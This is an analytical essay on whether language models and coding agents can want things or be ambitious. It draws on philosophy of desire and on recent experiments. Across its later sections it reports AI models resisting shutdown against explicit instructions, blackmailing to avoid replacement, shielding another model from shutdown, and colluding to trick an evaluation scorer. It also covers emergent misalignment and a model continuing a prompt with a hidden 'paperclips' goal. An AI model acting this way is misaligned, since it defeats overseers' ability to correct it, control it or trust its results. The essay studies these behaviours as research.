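Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run software, to make 20 tests pass. At first 12 pass. The agent changes the code, but then only 11 pass, so it undoes the change, reads the error messages and tries something else. After nine failed attempts it gets all 20 to pass, reports this and stops. Whether the agent wanted the tests to pass depends on what counts as wanting.

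Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version of the dispositional theory of desire, in which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A coding agent fixing a fault seems to meet this definition. It treats the date function as the source of the fault and rewrites it, which would work if the fault were there. When the rewrite fails, it looks for the fault elsewhere.

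People also want things they can do nothing about, such as a sunny day. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that hope for good weather but cannot act at all. On the pleasure theory, they have desires because they would be pleased if the sun came out. If so, the coding agent's nine failed attempts don't show that it wanted to succeed, which depends on whether it felt pleased by the tenth. It may write "Great, all tests pass!", but human programmers write this too, so a model could learn the phrase without feeling anything. The theory would support the feeling claim, but it may reverse cause and effect, since a runner seems to be pleased at winning because she wanted to win.

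The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defends a reward theory of desire, which holds that to want something is for the thought or perception of it to count as a reward in one's learning system. In people, a brain signal strengthens whatever led to an unexpectedly good result. Desire commonly leads to action and pleasure, but a person could want something without either. On this theory, the coding agent wants the tests to pass only if their passing works as a reward in the agent itself.

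### Why a reward in training is not yet a desire

Developers trained the agent with rewards, but this does not clearly satisfy Schroeder's condition. During training, the model attempts many programming problems. A checking program gives 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if they do not, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make successful steps more likely. Developers usually fix the weights before customers use the model. After that, when a customer's tests pass, the agent receives no reward and its weights stay the same.

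What remains is the disposition that the rewards produced. Suppose the model originally had a 20% chance of trying again after each failure, and training raised this to 95%. The chance that it would still be trying after ten failures is:

before training = 0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001

after training = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

This persistence is part of wanting the tests to pass according to the dispositional theory, but it may be only a habit according to the reward theory. A man could similarly keep going to the gym every morning after the part of his brain that made exercise rewarding had stopped working.

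Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models also learn during a conversation, from what they have just read, even though their weights stay fixed. The coding agent does this when it avoids a repair that has already failed. A failed test therefore has some of the same effect as a punishment. But the agent may simply be using the error message as evidence, which is different from receiving a signal that strengthens or weakens whatever behavior came before it.

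The reward also does not show which goal the agent has. The agent's repairs, like the chess program's moves, fit more than one goal: to make software work, to please users, or to produce a report showing 20 passes. These goals would lead to different behaviour if the agent could delete the tests that fail.

### Degrees of agency

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in work published in 2022 and 2024 that reinforcement learning matters because it teaches a system to use the effects of its own actions, a reason that has little to do with feeling. When a program learns to label photographs, the label it gives one photograph does not change which photograph comes next. A coding agent, however, may run a test that it expects to fail because the error message will help with its next step. Butlin concluded that reinforcement learners can be agents in a minimal sense, and that those that use a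 model of their surroundings to look ahead can act for reasons.

Leonard Dung, also a philosopher, treats agency as a matter of degree. He assesses how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan and whether it acts for reasons. The coding agent would do well on most of these measures but badly on autonomy, since a programmer chose its task. A bacterium needs no instructions but can't plan. Dung's approach makes it easier to see how a machine could come close to ambition in some respects but not others. However, a system could do well on all five measures without caring about rank or having a general wish to succeed.

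### Whether ChatGPT has beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in two. They ask whether language models represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They are confident that language models have internal representations. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second program then predicted from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The training games omitted one of the four possible opening moves, yet the model played just as well in games that began with it. This suggests that the model keeps track of the board. But a system can represent something without having goals, as a map does.

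They are less sure about desire, mainly because small changes in how a user words a request can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another, the next day, wants to write a good poem. Or a single aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the behaviour. Only the second reply would give a model a lasting goal, but a goal of pleasing whoever is using it would not look much like ambition.

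In the version of the paper that appeared in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein add coding agents, which they find hard to dismiss because these agents make long plans and revise them after failure. They also give three reasons for caution:

- Users set the agents' goals.
- Each session starts without any memory of earlier ones.
- The agents' dispositions may be a patchwork left by different stages of training and by the wording of the request, with no single set of goals behind them.

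Heylighen calls goals that users set "derived", but a person can really want something that someone else asked for, as a hired gardener wants a client's hedge to be level. The lack of memory is partly a product design choice, and ChatGPT can already save information from one conversation for later ones. The patchwork is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks a model could be ambitious, because ambition has to keep a person's efforts coherent over years.

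*AI Wellbeing* (2025) is less cautious. It examines a wide range of theories of belief and desire and concludes that most allow language agents to have both. One possible exception is the view that a desire must play exactly the role that scientific psychology discovers in humans, since a language agent's inner workings are so different from a brain's.

### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain the instability by comparing a chatbot to an improvising actor. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object and sticks with it, but a chatbot need not choose one and can just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well.

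Shanahan and colleagues think a conversation gradually narrows down which character a chatbot could be playing, but no single character is ever fixed in the underlying model. They hold that the model has no goals of its own behind the characters it plays. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. In their view, the chatbot was playing a familiar character, since both humans and fictional computers often talk about survival. They would presumably say the same about a chatbot that said it intended to become the greatest living novelist.

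"Role play with large language models" (2023) argues that role play can still cause harm. Someone who sends money to a bank account because of a chatbot's lies has lost it even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler.

The comparison with acting fits some activities better than others. An actor can play a jealous husband without being jealous. But an actor playing a plumber who mends a real sink has done some plumbing, and a coding agent playing a programmer really repairs the code. So role play may explain away a model's apparent feelings without explaining away its pursuit of a result. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about models before fine-tuning, the further training that turns them into products, and said it was unclear how far the comparison holds afterwards.

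### The character that training selects

Marks and colleagues, whose work Anthropic's *Persona selection model* summarizes for a wider audience, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it makes sense to ascribe goals to the Assistant, as it does to David, even if it is doubtful whether the model has any.

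Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from models that were trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests. These models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that a programmer who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the requests in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, the side effect disappeared, because a helpful programmer might write such code too.

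In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". The researchers think it very unlikely that anything in its training rewarded this goal, and suggest that the model took it from well-known stories about dangerous machines.

They expect harmful behaviour in AI systems to come from familiar traits, including ambition. If they are right, a company could produce an ambitious assistant by accident. For example, it might reward a sales agent for refusing to accept second place, which human writing usually associates with ambitious people. The training could then strengthen the other traits of an ambitious character.

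Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only part of the system that has goals. At one extreme, the model itself might have alien goals and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model might run the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, with no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users talking, it might learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored. The system would then pursue users' attention even though none of its characters cared about it.

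They also describe a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message. In the message, a coin flip decided whether the user would give the model a harmless problem about dice (heads) or ask for a program to help poison a city's water supply (tails). The message broke off just before the result. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. In 50 versions of the test with various tasks, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Before the further training, the model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

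The Assistant was not speaking at that point in the text, so a preference that shaped only what it says should not have affected the coin. The model itself may have the preference, or it may have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way, as a romance novelist arranges for the right people to meet. Marks and colleagues do not think such evidence is enough to tell which explanation is right.

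### The weights, the character or the conversation

In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. He avoids arguing over whether its desires are real by speaking of "quasi-desires", which a system has if people can interpret its behaviour as wanting something. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticises Chalmers for dealing mostly with the mechanics of talking to a model and leaving out phenomenology, or what experience is like. But Chalmers chose a weak notion on purpose, so having quasi-desires is only a very small step towards ambition.

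Chalmers considers the model, the hardware running it, a virtual copy of it, and the thread of a single conversation. According to the abstract of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, he favours virtual entities tied to a conversation and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains this with his example of an Amazon shopping cart, which may run on several machines around the world although the customer has only one cart. It also distinguishes virtual things from fictional ones, because a chatbot responds to what its user has just written, while a fictional character like Frodo cannot respond to a reader. This counts against Mallory's (2023) *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, which treats what chatbots say as a kind of make-believe.

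Ambition lasts, and its target rises after each success. None of these candidates fits that description well. The weights last, but they do not change as the agent completes tasks, so success during use cannot raise a target stored in them. A conversation can keep a record of successes and set a higher target, but it often ends within an hour. The trained character appears in millions of conversations, but what it achieves in one is usually unknown in the others. The best candidate would be a single thread that kept its memory for months and had a character trained to be eager to succeed.

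Suppose a user asks a language model for a story about a ruthless property developer, and it writes one that ends after she buys half of Chicago. The story is no more evidence that the model is ambitious than *Macbeth* is evidence that Shakespeare was. Now suppose the user tells the model to act as the same developer for a year, with a real bank account and a file of notes. It buys a building, then a street, and sets a higher target after each purchase. Its rivals would lose real deals, even though the developer is fictional.

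If anything is ambitious in the second case, it is the property developer the model plays in that one conversation. The ambition cannot simply belong to the model's weights, because the same weights may be producing a patient nursery teacher with no interest in property in another conversation. The developer's ambition is also borrowed, like the sales program's target, because the user wrote it into the instructions. It would be less clearly borrowed if the character had acquired it in training and showed it without being asked.

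### Training for success

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published a book in 2025 on the danger of superhuman AI, think training will produce something like wanting whether or not developers intend it. Their online supplement *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* begins with an AI trying to cure a disease. A few good guesses about drugs might be enough to cure Alzheimer's. Curing cancer or ageing would probably require a system that designs its own experiments, decides what it needs to learn and keeps going when it meets an obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when companies train AI to solve such problems, they will also train it to be tenacious.

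Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a machine to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov without any passion for chess, and do not claim that it would feel determined. They also expect its goals to differ from those its developers intended, and cite human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured whoever left more descendants, but it gave people separate desires for things like hot meals and attractive partners. Pursuing those desires generally led people to leave descendants, until birth control let them have sex without having children.

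This is a strong argument that training will make machines persistent, but a less convincing one that they will have lasting goals. Early humans had nobody to assign them tasks, so they needed built-in desires to get anything done. A coding agent gets its tasks from users, and training on thousands of different tasks may favour a readiness to work hard at whichever one comes next, rather than a lasting goal of its own.

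But all those assignments have success in common. A system rewarded in training for succeeding at programming, then at research, then at sales might come to value success itself, whatever counts as success in the next task. This would be very close to the "generalized striving for success" in Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller's definition of ambition. Developers would have supplied the generality missing from the sales program just by varying the tasks.

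### Having a goal and having a will

In a post for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Robin K. Hill criticizes Nick Bostrom for assuming that anything with a goal has a will. Nobody thinks a printer that keeps producing blank pages is driven to use up the world's paper. She argues that a neural network that learns to recognize zebras does not want to learn, because its code only adds to or subtracts from its weights, and that any will involved came from the people who built it.

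Hill defines an act of volition as whatever produces a goal, and looks for where one could occur in a computer. She uses the Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with symbols on a tape, a set of states and a table of rules. A goal could be written on the tape, but something would have to put it there. If volition were one of the states or rules, its presence in the machine would also need explaining. A random error could not be volition, because volition is deliberate. She also rejects the idea that volition might emerge from the whole machine, because she thinks emergent properties are projected onto it by observers.

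The same search would fail in a brain, where no single cell contains a decision and every state has an earlier cause. Some emergent properties are also more than projections. A traffic jam makes people late whether or not anyone notices it, even though a description of each car might never mention the jam. Hill's claim that programmers put goals in beforehand is also less true of trained systems, which may have goals that nobody wrote or intended.

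Her distinction is still useful. She cites Schroeder's comparison of desires to commands, which are satisfied when the world changes to match them. The coding agent was given a command, "make the tests pass", but so was a translation program asked to put those words into French. The difference is that the command guides the agent's actions. On the dispositional theory, that is enough for the agent to want the tests to pass, but it is not enough for volition in Hill's sense, because the goal came from the programmer's message.

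Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since a machine that persistently pursues the wrong goal is dangerous wherever the goal came from. But the source of a machine's next goal matters a great deal to whether it is ambitious. An agent that valued success in general would have a reason to look for another task when it ran out of work. The coding agent does nothing after its 20 tests pass until somebody sends it another message.

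## How language models behave when ambition could show (2022–2026)

A coding agent that waits for its next message shows no ambition, but it also has little opportunity to show any. Researchers have given language models more opportunity by asking them what they want, leaving them running without a task, offering them prizes and telling them that a shutdown was coming. Behaviour that looks ambitious in these tests could come from a task that somebody assigned, from imitation of human writing or from a goal of the model's own.

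### Asking a model what it wants

The simplest way to test a language model for ambition is to ask it. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published a collection of test questions written by language models, including multiple-choice questions about the risks of advanced AI. A model that picks the answer favouring more power has stated a desire for it, but there are several reasons to doubt that the answer shows a real desire.

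Models' answers to these questions vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reused the questions and also asked them without the answer options. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

Developers also influence what models say about themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, describes the character it wants Claude to have. If Claude says it doesn't want power, it may only have learned that this is the right thing to say. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* argues that one Claude model had learned to give approved answers about itself.

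A model's answers can also depend on what it has just read. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model gave a 41% chance that its welfare matters morally, but lowered this to 15–35% after seeing internal documents and a draft of Anthropic's report on the model. A person might also change her mind after reading such documents, so a changed answer does not always indicate randomness.

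*Repertoires, Not Scores*, a paper about cultural values, proposes a way to tell the difference. It compares how far preferences shift when the context changes in substance with how far they shift when only incidental details change. Suppose a model's support for taking more power changes by 30 percentage points when the setting changes from a charity to an army, but by 5 points when researchers merely reword the question:

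persistence = 30 ÷ 5 = 6

If rewording also changed the answer by 30 points, the ratio would be 1, and the answers would reveal little about the model. A high ratio would still not show whether the model wanted power or had learned what people say about charities and armies. To settle that, the answers would have to predict something else the model does, as with the ambition questionnaire.

### An agent with nothing to do

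In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) set up agents that kept running without waiting for new messages. Whenever a model finished a reply, his program restarted it with the notes it had written to itself. The agents had a lasting memory and could message a human operator. Their instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles a run. Seven of the 18 agents started projects, four experimented on their own thinking, and seven philosophised about their own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of its runs.

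One o3 agent began by exploring how ants find food. It then invented a route-finding algorithm with a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, and wrote a program to test it. Because it couldn't run code, it worked through the program step by step and found four faults. Nobody had asked for any of this. The agent had found its own next task several times, which the coding agent never did.

But no agent asked for more capabilities, tried to continue beyond its session or complained about the limits of its tools. This is some evidence against ambition, because the agents could have asked the operator for more. It is not strong evidence, since the runs were short and the agents had little to gain in this setting.

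The instructions also described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so exploration was arguably an assigned task. That would explain why the agents kept busy, but not why the models behaved so differently under the same instructions. Szeider attributes the differences to training. He thinks GPT-5 and o3 are strongly biased towards completing tasks, and that the agents' talk about their own minds most plausibly comes from human text.

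Researchers could test this by telling agents that they are free to stop and nobody will read their work. If an agent carried on, finished a project and chose a harder one, the instruction to explore would no longer explain its persistence. Researchers could also offer extra memory or computing time that was useless for the current project and see whether any agent accepted it.

### Preferences for difficult work

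Developers now measure some models' preferences before releasing them. *Task Preferences* summarizes part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic had models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600. The best predictors of their choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were.

Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that involved more "agency", meaning complexity and independent exploration. These preferences resemble the statement about challenging goals on Hirschi and Spurk's ambition scale. They also resemble the achievement motive, which someone can have without wanting to get ahead, as a cabinetmaker who likes difficult joints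 may.

*Model Welfare*, another part of the same summary, reports that the model's stated preferences correlated with measurements of emotion concepts in its internal activity. This suggests that the preferences are connected to something inside the model, but a model that predicts human writing needs to represent emotions whether or not it has any. Thezvi adds in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that models' answers about themselves depend heavily on the setting, and that an obvious welfare assessment by Anthropic is an unusual one.

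Training could easily produce a preference for difficult tasks, since developers reward models for solving them. To test whether this preference affects what a model does as well as how it answers questions, researchers could give an agent a long list of real jobs and let it choose the order. An ambitious agent should tend to choose harder jobs as it succeeds, even if easy ones would please the user just as much.

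### Whether a model's choices fit together

If a model has goals of its own, its preferences should be reasonably consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by having 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average value and a variance, which allows for inconsistent answers:

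chance of choosing A over B = Φ((value of A − value of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If A has a value of 1, B has a value of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the chance of choosing A is Φ(1), or about 84%.

If a model chose a parrot over a holiday, a holiday over a bicycle and a bicycle over a parrot, no set of values could describe its preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed such a circle. A model's values also predicted some of its choices in ordinary language, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest value in more than 60% of their answers to these questions.

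Larger models also tended to value situations as means to an end. In one kind of test, one starting point might lead to a good outcome with a probability of 70% and another with a probability of 20%. Larger models' preferences between starting points tended to match these probabilities more closely. Instrumental convergence requires this sort of reasoning.

The researchers also rated how much power each outcome would give an AI. The models moderately favoured non-coercive power, but this preference did not grow with capability, and more capable models were more strongly opposed to coercive power. However, larger models were less favourable towards futures in which their present preferences had been reversed.

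Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". But a good imitator of people would give similar answers, because people's preferences are fairly consistent too, and many people like influence and dislike violence. Larger models' values were also more alike, which the researchers suspect comes from training on much the same text.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment that could be adapted to test for imitation. The researchers told models about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which were worth the same although people treated them differently. A model cannot have learned a preference for Tanas from human writing. Researchers could invent two public offices with equal powers and tell a model that people admire the holders of only one. If the model preferred whichever office they described as admired, it would be following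 other people's tastes. A consistent preference for whichever office gave the model itself more influence would be harder to explain as imitation.

### From choosing to trying

Small changes in context can alter a model's choices considerably. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that every model tested was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt emphasised pleasure instead of usefulness, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to do so. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36%. People's choices also depend on such cues, so the models may still have preferences, but an average over many wordings may not describe any particular situation very well.

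*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering the questions than when playing the games. A model's questionnaire answers may therefore poorly predict what it will do when it has something to win.

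Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first measured the preferences of seven models, using much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models in the prompt that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country.

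For each comparison, Zhou and Ackerman changed one part of the prompt. Three other language models then judged the two pieces of work without seeing the prompts:

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
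| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The models could do better work, since an appeal for effort improved it, but offering them a preferred outcome was no better than offering nothing.

This experiment comes close to separating the three explanations. An appeal for effort is an instruction, and models followed it. The phrase "world-class" gives a model a better writer to imitate, and the writing improved. If the models had a goal of their own, offering a prize they preferred should have improved their work, but it had no detectable effect. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which might suggest that they cared about something, though Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained them to oppose.

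Still, a person forced to choose which of two countries' citizens to save might work equally hard for either. The models may also have realised that the sponsor was imaginary. None of the prizes was success for the model itself, so a test of ambition should offer rewards such as public credit or a more important assignment. If these improved the model's work and equally detailed but irrelevant prizes did not, the model's own goals would be a more convincing explanation.

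### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

Ambition also requires persistence, and a model's mistakes can show whether it keeps pursuing the same thing. Hägele and colleagues divided mistakes into bias, which is consistent from one attempt to the next, and variance, which is not:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose a user asks an agent to order 10 chairs, and researchers repeat the test four times. If it orders 14 every time, the bias is 4, the error is 16 and the incoherence is 0. The agent might be pursuing some other goal, such as pleasing the supplier. If it orders 6, 14, 6 and 14, no single goal would explain the orders. The average is right, but the variance is 16, so the incoherence is 1.

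The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their mistakes became.

Because harder questions might themselves lead to longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much less coherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

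This is evidence against lasting goals in the models Hägele and colleagues tested, but incoherence can mislead because it measures the share of error that comes from variance. If a better model reduces bias² from 12 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, its incoherence rises from 25% to 75% even though it has become more consistent. The researchers also used tasks with well-defined answers and believed that the training objectives fitted those tasks. They say bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers specify the objective badly.

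Their method also compares separate attempts. An agent might pursue profit throughout one attempt and fame throughout the next, which would look incoherent even though it never wavered in either. This pattern would fit Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session produces a separate agent. To detect this kind of persistence, researchers would have to follow one agent through a series of different tasks and check whether its departures from instructions kept serving the same goal.

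For now, imperfect execution of assigned tasks explains most of these failures well enough. The incoherence also limits how much ambition a model could have in practice, since achieving an ambition usually requires pursuing the same goal for a long time.

### Karma and kings

Until 2026, researchers had little chance to see whether AI agents would compete for standing in large groups. In January of that year Moltbook opened, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on one another's contributions. By the end of March, Moltbook reported more than 2.3 million posts and 14 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Agents can gain followers and a score called karma. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) also describes a leaderboard based on karma.

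Some agents sound ambitious. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists one called KingMolt, whose description is "The King of Moltbook", and another that says it is "speedrunning" karma, gamers' slang for finishing a game as fast as possible. The same list ranks agents by how often they lie on the shortest path between two others in the network. KingMolt came ninth, and the agent in first place, which presents itself as a cultural publication, scored more than seven times as high.

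These descriptions may not be the agents' own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an agent driven by a language model, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* notes that the site does not restrict human participation. A human operator could also have chosen the name KingMolt and told the agent to collect karma. Even without such instructions, an agent on a site modelled on Reddit might joke about karma because Reddit's users do. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting there is social or an "as-if performance".

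Most agents do not seem to have competed. The data behind *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* include about 175,000 distinct agents, while Moltbook claimed more than 2.8 million on its homepage. The data omit about a fifth of the comments, but this probably does not account for the whole difference.

An experiment could separate these explanations better than reading profiles. Researchers could create identical agents with no instruction to seek popularity, then hide the karma scores from half of them. If the agents that saw the scores changed their posts to win more karma, the scores would be affecting their behaviour. Replacing karma with an unfamiliar measure of standing would reduce the influence of what human users say about karma. The researchers could then offer each agent a choice between a score of 10 when everyone else has 5 and a score of 12 when everyone else has 20. An agent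 that wants rank rather than points should choose the 10.

The strategic games provide some evidence on this last point. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* reports that concern about the gap between players' payoffs explained very little of the models' behaviour in either the questions or the games. A model that badly wanted to finish ahead should have shown some of this concern, though it is not quite the same as a wish for public standing.

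Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, also observed five models in seven settings and found behaviour that often seemed considerate towards other models. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration overall, and more towards larger models than smaller ones. That difference could reflect deference to rank or a belief that larger models are more likely to have experiences. Cassel and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model acted out of concern for another.

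Ambition in Spinoza's sense is a desire for esteem, so one might also check how a model treats people who praise it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models for advice on realistic decisions, including one about a candidate who had complimented one language model and dismissed another. If a model favoured candidates who praised it, that would suggest a bias towards itself. To show a desire for esteem, it would also have to act to earn more praise.

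### Whether models try to survive

Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, although Heylighen argued that AI systems do nothing to keep themselves going. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes prevented a shutdown to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

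*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, may explain why models resist shutdown. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may have no clear indication of which instruction takes priority. In the researchers' version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately complied in 84% of 1,000 trials when warned that it must allow shutdown. Compliance rose to 100% when they stated clearly that this instruction came first, and stayed at 100% when they said that a newer model would replace it.

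They also moved the shutdown to the end of the task. A model that wants to survive should still resist at that point, even though resisting no longer helps it finish the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time, so the assigned task explains their earlier resistance better than a wish to survive does. Gemini's reasoning also suggested that it sometimes mistook the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle.

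According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% after researchers told it that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. They concluded that unclear instructions could not fully explain the resistance. A natural next step would be to test what Grok 4 does when the shutdown comes after it has finished its task.

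Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about how much this distinction matters. Some thought a model protecting its current task is much less worrying than one with a lasting wish to survive, because clear instructions can change the task. Others replied that a model without any lasting wish poses much the same danger if it works out afresh in each session that staying on is useful. That is a good point about safety, but the distinction still matters for ambition, because a model that resists shutdown only until it has solved its maths problems is no more ambitious than Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

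In research by Anthropic, most models facing replacement turned to blackmail even without an explicit goal. Their reasoning sometimes included self-preservation. The researchers thought the cause might be a combination of an inherent desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the situation. The models may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine. Researchers could test this by varying how much the situation resembled fiction while keeping the threat the same. If the models stopped resisting in a mundane setting, imitation would be the better explanation.

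Models also protect one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of another model, with which it had previously worked well, in 99.7% of trials. Google DeepMind researchers had found that self-preserving behaviour almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal. The prompts in this study did not stress one, so an overemphasised task cannot explain the result. A wish to survive does not explain it well either, since the model was protecting another model. It may have been imitating the loyal companions common in human stories, and Cassel and colleagues' warning about inferring concern from behaviour applies here too.

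### Wanting a good score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked together for days to trick the evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats. The obvious reason to trick a scorer is to get a better score, which is different from wanting to survive or gain power.

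An assigned task explains much of this, since an agent trying to do well in a test has a reason to raise its score by whatever means work. Imitation seems to explain less, although people also cheat in exams. Training on many different tasks may have made scoring well a goal in itself, which is the most interesting possibility for the question of ambition.

The agents' cheating does not show whether they had such a goal, because the evaluation itself gave them a reason to seek a high score. To separate these explanations, researchers could give agents useful work in a safe, closed setting, tell them convincingly that nobody would score it, and include an irrelevant scoring system that they could examine. If the agents ignored that system, their pursuit of high scores probably depended on the assigned task. If they kept trying to raise the irrelevant score across many kinds of work, even when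 this made the work worse, neither the task nor ordinary human habits would explain it very well.
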